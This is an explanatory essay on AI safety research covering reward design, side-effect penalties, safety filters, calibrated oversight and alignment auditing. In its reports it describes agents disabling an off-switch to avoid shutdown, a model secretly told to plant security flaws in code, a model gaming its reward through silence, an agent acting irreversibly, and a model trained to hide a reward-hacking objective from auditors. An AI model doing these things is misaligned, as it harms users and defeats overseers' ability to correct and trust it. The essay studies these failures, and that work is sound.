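Overseers can judge an objection or a confession only if they understand the work it concerns. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study also examined 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though comments are only a rough measure of understanding.

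Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and at short notice question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence. The researchers may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person must show that they understood it when the team approved the work.

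The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, it must pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, which should make them more willing to admit what they do not know.

Auditors need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

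1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With f = 5%, it takes 90.

No laboratory has yet tried these audits. The proposal also does not require researchers to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. The team that trained GPT-4o on insecure code could have passed an audit by describing its data and methods perfectly, even though experts found the resulting misalignment highly unexpected.

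## Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous

A machine can act cautiously in situations unlike those it has experienced, even if nobody understands the dangers well enough to recognise them. This requires some measure of what the machine has experienced and a safe response to everything else. It also assumes that unfamiliar situations are more likely to be harmful than familiar ones.

### Rewards that hold only where someone tested them

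Designers write a reward with particular surroundings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in a world that contains only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, to which the reward assigns an arbitrary value, and drives into it.

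Their remedy is to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the world where she tested it, and not as a definition that holds everywhere. Let φ count the features of a route, such as its dirt, grass and lava cells, and let the true reward be a weighted sum, w·φ. Alice writes the weights w̃, which lead the robot to a route with counts φ̃ in the training world. If she tends to choose weights that produce good behaviour there, Bayes' rule gives

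P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over the routes that each reward she could have written would produce. The fraction is large if Alice's reward led to a better route, judged by w, than the alternatives would have.

In a small example grid, the robot can reach the target during training by crossing either four dirt cells or two grass cells. Alice's weights are −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, which she never thought about. There are six possible rewards. Dirt is −1 and grass −3, or the reverse, and in both cases lava is −10, 0 or 10. All six start equally likely, β is 1, and the robot always takes the best route under the reward it receives.

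If dirt has the smaller penalty, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6. Three of the six rewards lead to each route, so the fraction is e^−4 / (3e^−4 + 3e^−6), or about 0.29. If grass has the smaller penalty, the routes are worth −12 and −2, and the fraction is about 0.000015. The three rewards that penalize dirt less therefore each have a probability of almost exactly one third, and the other three share about 1 in 20,000. The robot has learned that Alice prefers dirt but nothing about lava, because the lava weight made no difference in a world without lava.

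In the test world, the robot can take the four dirt cells again or a shortcut over one dirt cell and one lava cell.

| Weight of lava | Dirt route | Lava shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | −11 |
| 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 10 | −4 | 9 |
| Average | −4 | −1 |
| Worst case | −4 | −11 |

A robot that takes Alice's zero literally crosses the lava, and so does one that maximises the average reward. Only a robot that plans for the worst case stays on the dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw samples of w from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. Comparing routes this way requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designers set the value of the starting position to zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Measuring rewards against typical behaviour in training worked best in the researchers' tests, probably because the test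 maps still offered routes much like the training ones.

The test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a feature that identified lava, it avoided lava reliably, while a robot that optimised the literal reward often drove through it. In a more realistic version, the robot had no lava feature and perceived each cell only as 50 noisy measurements. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward depended directly on those measurements, since rewards that penalised lava-like readings fitted the training world as well as hers did. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, so the robot couldn't tell that the cell was unfamiliar.

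Planning for the worst case also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about them. A harm present in the training world is a more serious problem. Suppose designers tested their delivery robot in a hospital with a wheel wash, and their reward always sent the robot straight past it. Inverse reward design would count this as evidence that washing the wheels is not worth the time.

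### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to uncertainty about how the world works. Its agent starts with a collection of world models and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. If β is 0.95 and four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, the agent plans for the worst case among the first three.

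On its own, such an agent would try very little, so it has a mentor. The agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the agent asks the mentor to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

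Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the initial probability of a "doomed" copy of the true world, which is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Observations made before E therefore support both worlds equally, and if β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or hands over to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, and nobody has to recognise it when it happens.

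The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period would help by making the true world and its doomed copy more probable. But the calculations are intractable for all but very simple collections of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit of infinite time. The collection must also include the true world, and E must be simple enough for the models to represent.

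The proof does not assume that E is bad, so an agent this pessimistic also avoids causing beneficial events that have never happened before. The theorem also does not protect against harms that have a precedent. If a porter has already wheeled bacteria from one ward to another, the theorem does not rule out the robot doing the same.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, instead give unfamiliar states a neutral starting value. When their agent reaches a state it did not know existed, it assigns that state the average value of the states it already knows. If those are worth 2, 5 and 8, the new one starts at 5, and the agent revises this value as it explores. The agent's total loss of reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as it does for the best methods that are given every state from the start.

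This result assumes what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which is that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. Under that assumption, the "neutral" value is optimistic and leads the agent to explore states that are probably worse than home. That makes sense in their setting because every episode restarts from the same safe state, so a disaster affects at most the rest of one episode, but a hospital can't restart after an outbreak.

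### Turning ignorance into a failure set

The latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which kept a robot arm from spilling sweets, relies on a world model that may be wrong in situations its training data don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, showed this with a simulated car. The training data included no runs in which the car entered a certain forbidden area. When the world model predicted such a run, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would have no reason to intervene.

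Their system, UNISafe, measures how little the world model knows. An ensemble of five or ten small networks learns to predict the next latent state from the present state and action. The networks train on the same data from different random starting points, so they usually agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. The measure of ignorance is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

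where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two networks predict which way a tower will fall. If both give left and right a 50% chance, their average is just as spread out as each prediction, so u is 0. If one is certain of left and the other of right, the average is again 50–50 but neither prediction has any spread, so u is log 2, or about 0.69. The fall is hard to predict in both cases, but only the second reveals a lack of knowledge.

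Conformal calibration then sets a threshold, ε. For a robot that plays Jenga, Seo and colleagues took 30 held-out runs and found the level of u that 10% of each run's steps exceeded. They set ε to the 28th lowest of these levels. A new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying below ε for at least 90% of its steps. As with other alarms calibrated on harmless runs, the guarantee covers only false alarms.

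Finally, the filter treats ignorance as a failure. It replaces the function ℓ(z), which is negative in states that people have labelled as failures, with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε. Reachability analysis then works out when the robot must turn back to avoid both, so the robot can act before it reaches the edge of what the model knows. If even the safest available action would take u above the threshold, the robot halts.

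### What UNISafe prevented and what it cost

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
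| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous, in addition to known failures, cut the failure rate by a third, but the filter had to override 38% of the robot's actions. The cruder measure, which does not separate ignorance from chance, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Training only on successes, with unfamiliarity as the only warning sign, worked about as well as using known failures alone. In a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction, the failure rate was 52% with no filter, 49% with known failures only and 22% with UNISafe.

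A separate test with the simulated car shows how much the results depend on the threshold. The filter was trained on 1,000 safe runs, so its training data included no examples of the danger.

| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 93% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 43% | 98% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 96% | 85% |

The calibrated threshold did well here, but an overseer facing a truly new hazard would have no unsafe states to check it against and would not know whether it was too high.

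The Jenga robot had to take a block from a real tower and put it on top. Its 720 training runs included 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter for known failures, even though they had made that filter stricter for a fairer comparison. Collapse was a labelled failure for both filters, so this test mainly measures how well UNISafe prevents a familiar harm when unfamiliar movements lead to it.

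Enough examples of failure can make the measure of ignorance unnecessary. In another car test, Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random runs, some of which hit an obstacle, to 1,000 safe runs. With no random runs, balanced accuracy was 84% for UNISafe and 50% for the filter without that measure. With 50 random runs, the figures were 93% and 84%. With 500 or more, both filters reached 97%.

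Seo and colleagues also had to manually remove the penalty for unfamiliar situations beyond the edge of the map. The car could safely avoid the obstacle by driving there, but the world model had learned nothing about that area, so UNISafe would have treated a successful escape as a failure. The researchers didn't need a list of hazards to make this exception, but they did need to know that leaving the map was harmless.

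### Failure detectors that have seen only success

A simpler system can raise an alarm and leave the response to a person. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect. Even when the task was simply to put a square on a peg, one robot failed in several ways: it dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted or never picked it up. The detectors score how far the robot's observations or planned actions depart from those in successful runs, then compare the score with a threshold that changes during the task. The best score for each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where guessing would give 50%.

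Changed surroundings caused many false alarms. One robot had learned to wipe up spills with white and gray towels and then had to use a green one. Another had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds from the original surroundings, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new surroundings helped, but this requires someone to notice the change and confirm that those runs went well. The alarms had some basis, since the robots usually failed in these surroundings and even their successes were often slow or jerky.

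*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) adds a second warning sign to separate harmless novelty from trouble. Its system, FIPER, generates many possible next movements and measures how scattered they are. A robot that has never seen a green towel but can still fold it should produce a few clear options, such as starting from the left or the right. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the movements are scattered.

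Across five tasks, requiring both signs caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful runs alone. Accepting either sign caught every failure but left only 5% of successful runs alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail. Requiring both signs would give 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones. Accepting either would give 100 correct alarms and 855 false ones, so a flagged run would be barely more likely to fail than one picked at random. Setting the thresholds more strictly, with both signs still required, left 84% of successful runs alone but caught only 72% of failures. *PREFAIL* (2026) likewise criticises novelty-based detectors for flagging runs as failures too early.

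### When familiar situations are harmful

Römer and colleagues also compared runs with a changed set-up to runs with the original one. On average, their measure of unfamiliarity was higher for failures in the original set-up than for successes in the changed one. The premise that unfamiliar situations are dangerous therefore works fairly well for a robot's own mistakes. For example, a robot that drops a block soon sees a scene that no successful run contained.

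This approach works less well for harm that doesn't prevent the task from being completed, because these detectors define failure as not completing the task. By that definition, a hospital robot that delivers clean linen on contaminated wheels has succeeded, and 50 such deliveries would teach a detector that contaminated wheels are normal.

Experience can also make a visible hazard familiar without making it safer. The robot might stop at the first oxygen hose it sees on the floor. If a nurse moves the hose, and engineers later add the recording to the training data, the next hose will look less strange. After the robot has passed twenty hoses without catching one, a measure of unfamiliarity may no longer flag the next one, although it could still be attached to a patient. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their world model can make wrong predictions even in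 situations that count as familiar.

This approach lets some harmless novelties through. The Jenga filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, because the networks' predictions still agreed. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot halted, which is safe for a stationary arm but not for every robot.

### Language models that carry on

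What counts as unfamiliar is harder to define for a language model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) explains that available guard models have already trained on vast safety datasets, so researchers struggle to find failures that are new to these models. If someone published a collection of new failures, developers would probably train their next models on it, and it would soon stop working as a test of unfamiliar failures.

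Other studies test the easier skill of stopping when there is a visible reason to. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents, written with the help of an automated pipeline. One task in each pair is sound. The other has a single flaw, such as a missing detail, contradictory records, a broken tool or a risk that emerges along the way, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

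The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible. One cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Developers have released more capable models since, but the study found that models' ability to hold back was largely independent of their ability to solve tasks, so greater capability alone may not help.

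Asking for help is also difficult for these systems. On *HiL-Bench*, a test described in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026), leading models completed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to work out what was missing and ask for it.

Models that control robots or answer questions about what a robot sees have similar trouble. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained in about 43% of the cases where it should have. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models ambiguous or impossible instructions for robots. Most often, the models picked one plausible object without asking which the user meant, and in 430 cases they invented an object that was not in the scene. Larger versions of GPT-5.4 did little better than smaller ones, and more reasoning made the model less likely to stop.

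## Limiting side effects and irreversible change

Designers don't have to define harm to limit how much a robot changes its surroundings. They assume that people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a large change nobody asked for is more likely to do damage than good. In a hospital ward, the limit would still apply to oxygen hoses after they have become familiar, because pulling one loose changes the ward just as much as it did when they were new.

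Some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase while hurrying across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out omelettes, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

total reward = task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state)

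The baseline state is a point of comparison, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how much that difference matters.

### Two measures of change

Relative reachability measures how far the agent has put other states out of reach. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. If the agent cannot get there at all, R is 0. With |S| states in total,

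d = (1/|S|) × sum over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which designers can generate at random. Damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one people really have. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts

λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

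Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of 10 squares, and a vase between two of them blocks the direct route. The vase is either whole or broken, so there are 20 states. With γ = 1, the robot can reach all 20 while the vase is whole but only 10 once it is broken, so breaking it gives d = 10/20 = 0.5. For AUP, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, for which the robot could collect 6 and 4 points after waiting, 0 and 5 after breaking the vase, and 5.5 and 4.5 after going round it. Compared with waiting, breaking the vase changes these values by 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by 6 + 4 gives 0.7. Going round gives 0.1. The table uses a weight of 4 for both measures.

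| Action | Task reward | Reachability lost | Total | AUP change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the vase | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Go round | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With relative reachability, it goes around the vase at any penalty weight above 2. With AUP, it does so at weights between about 1.7 and 90. Above 90, it waits forever, because the penalty for even the detour exceeds the reward.

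The penalty also increases with the amount of damage. Adding a second vase would give 40 states, and the penalty would be 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the maximum penalty in both cases and provides no reason to spare the second vase.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife, 2018 to 2020

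Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. When the baseline was instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, agents left the sushi on the belt. But with this baseline, an agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt often put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the agent.

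Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. They tested agents in five grids, each designed to elicit a different side effect. The table shows which ones the agents avoided.

| Penalty | Crate stuck in a corner | Person bumped into | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Person's pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
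| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone does not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, since avoiding shutdown makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. Every penalised agent in the table had a perfect model of its grid. A version of AUP without a model failed the off-switch test because it did not look far enough ahead to connect disabling the switch with staying on.

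These grids had few states. *SafeLife*, a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions, and its patterns of living cells can change chaotically when an agent just walks past. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, called side effects a "large and unsolved problem" and judged that both measures needed more research before they could work in such environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. They measured side effects as disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignored.

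On four tasks, AUP agents caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of the side effects that agents without a penalty caused. They earned less reward only on the third task. A simpler penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in some static tasks, but agents using it usually earned nothing when new cells kept appearing at random. The results also depended on the number of auxiliary goals in a way Turner and colleagues could not explain. AUP worked well with one goal and poorly with four or eight, although it had needed about five in a small grid.

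Nobody told these agents that crates or green cells mattered, but the researchers knew and used that knowledge to set the penalty weights. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best score, which included safety. Designers would have no such score for a truly new hazard.

The agent must also be able to represent the change. If a hospital robot's state included the bacteria on each ward, relative reachability could penalise it for contaminating a clean ward even if nobody knew that bacteria cause disease. A robot that perceives only camera images would not detect the contamination.

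### Small changes, inaction and the choice of baseline

A small change can do great harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty is lower for a little toxic waste than for a larger amount of oxygen, whatever weight the penalty is given. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that toxic waste would make harder to achieve, such as keeping fish alive downstream, but then they need to know what the waste might damage.

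Some large changes are harmless. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually alters the weather, so an agent that predicts accurately may conclude that every action has a huge impact and do nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. These probabilities would be averaged over disturbances the agent did not cause. No method did this when they wrote.

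Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when a system is driving a car on a highway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reply that the baseline need not be safe, because its purpose is to represent what happens by default and so separate the agent's effects from everything else. This is a reasonable way to define side effects, but it leaves some harms unpenalized. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the agent's actions are compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car is not penalized. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a baseline for each task.

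The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the very start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt. Continuing to reward the agent while its task stays done would remove that incentive. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off, and they consider the choice of baseline unsolved.

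They also warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow. Designers who start with a high weight and lower it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

### Letting observed harm set the weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight while the system is in use. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), also replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker AI models or any other source of scores.

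At each step, the main AI system has several possible actions and gives each a utility, U(s, a). One of them is a baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person. Each overseer i gives every action a score, qᵢ(s, a). The penalty is the summed distance from the baseline's scores:

Δ(s, a) = sum of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a). It then receives a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 for the harm observed, and updates the weight:

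λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size.

Suppose three overseers score a minimal software fix, the baseline, at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. They score a more thorough fix at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, so Δ = 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the minimal fix has utility 0.3 and the thorough fix has utility 1.0, the system chooses the thorough fix while the weight λ is below 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each harmful choice raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless choices cancel one harmful choice, so λ has no net change at a harm rate of 1 in 20.

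Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the baseline. The weight cannot rise more than one step above λ̄, because the baseline causes no loss, and this limits how far the average can exceed α. If λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0 and the other values are as before, the limit is 26% after 100 steps and 7.1% after 1,000.

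The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the baseline is harmless, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system observes each loss correctly.

### Sabotaged code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the patch with the least effort was the baseline. In half the cases, the model received secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

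The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, gives the expected share of issues solved by a rule that chooses between patches at random. The rule picks the thorough patch just often enough to accept the same share of sabotage, and otherwise picks the baseline.

| Setting | Sabotaged patches accepted | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
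| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO came close to its targets, but at these settings it solved less than one percentage point more issues than random choice would. The update rule can hold harm near the target even if the overseers are poor at spotting flaws, so meeting the target is weak evidence that the overseers can spot flaws.

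Random choice does require knowing the sabotage rate in advance. CCO adapts when that rate changes. In one test with a 5% target, sabotage attempts rose from 20% to 80% of cases partway through. After the rise, CCO accepted 6.1%, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted 18.2%.

In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, agents play text games in which success may involve lying, stealing or violence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two games under five Haiku overseers, each assigned one ethical concern, such as honesty. With a 10% target, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in the first game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the second. The average reward also fell, from 54 to 49 in the first and from 435 to 332 in the second.

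### Harm that nobody records

The overseers in CCO do not need to name a hazard. If several of them score an action unusually, the system may avoid it even if none can explain why. But the update works only if something recognises the harm itself. In the SWE-bench test, the researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had requested those flaws. In MACHIAVELLI, a model counted violations in 13 written categories, and the same counts determined which action was the baseline.

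If the hospital used CCO, a round that spread bacteria unnoticed would count as harmless, so the weight would fall and the system would become less cautious. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a weight of 0.5 would reach zero after 100 such rounds. Any unusual score an overseer had given the route through the isolation ward would then have no effect.

Late discovery is less serious. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss is discovered within D steps, the limit on the average increases by only D/T. The hospital could therefore learn from infections it traces weeks later, but not from those it never traces.

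The guarantee also does not prevent a first catastrophe. In one of Overman and Bayati's constructions, the system starts with a weight of zero and causes harm at every step until the weight has risen enough to stop it. If the harmful action has a utility advantage of 1 and a penalty of 1, the values of η and α above allow 11 harms in a row. A high initial weight would avoid this, but it would fall after every harmless step, and the harmful action could eventually become attractive. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

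### Staying close to human behaviour

Designers can also limit change by keeping an agent's actions close to what people already do. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the actions a person might take by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often people take them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for a person. If people would cause a disaster once in 10,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it at most once in 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that quantilizers help prevent side effects but provide no way to measure them.

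Developers of language models often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a model before and after reinforcement learning, which measures how much its output probabilities have changed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the original model behaves recklessly once in 1,000 times, and reckless behaviour earns 1 point more. The trained model is then reckless about 0.7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. If a behaviour has a probability of exactly zero in the original model, its probability stays at zero after training.

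In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that in a new situation, a careful imitator of people must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can exploit this uncertainty. They prove that after an event that has never happened before, an agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy with only a limited increase in its KL divergence from the imitator. The bound on this increase depends mainly on how simple the agent's goal and the event are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and their number falls extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run.

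Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The model played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. With 10 nats, it did so less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from about 1 in 22,000 to certainty. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent probably stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people the imitator was copying.

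Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If three models assign an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probability left over goes to asking for help. As long as the plausible models include the correct one, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. There is no practical way to compute the imitator yet, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small collection of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

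Even a perfect version would protect only against things that people avoid, which in the hospital do not include carrying bacteria between wards.

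## Searching for harmful behaviour that nobody has named

If infections rise across a hospital, investigators can look for the cause without first suspecting the robot's wheels. They might follow staff and machines on their rounds, take swabs, read cleaning records and compare the affected wards with the others. They form a guess from each clue and use it to decide what to check next.

An alignment audit applies this approach to a trained AI model. The auditors know that something may be wrong but don't know what. They put the model in many different situations and sample its responses repeatedly, since harmful behaviour may be rare. If they have access, they also inspect the model's internal activity or its training data. They then form guesses about what is wrong and test them in new situations.

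Suppose a model puts chocolate in a lasagne recipe. It may have learned this from bad recipes, or it may have learned that chocolate earns high scores from its graders in training. If bad recipes are the cause, the model's poems and code should look normal. If they contain oddities too, the grading explanation becomes more plausible, and the auditors can check for other things that graders might reward.

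### A blind auditing game

Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault and hiding it from the auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model on fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model began to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favour. The researchers also trained it to conceal this tendency.

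Four teams then investigated the model for concerning behaviour without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Full | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Full, but used only the model's outputs | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Outputs only | No | No discovery after 14 | More than 70 |

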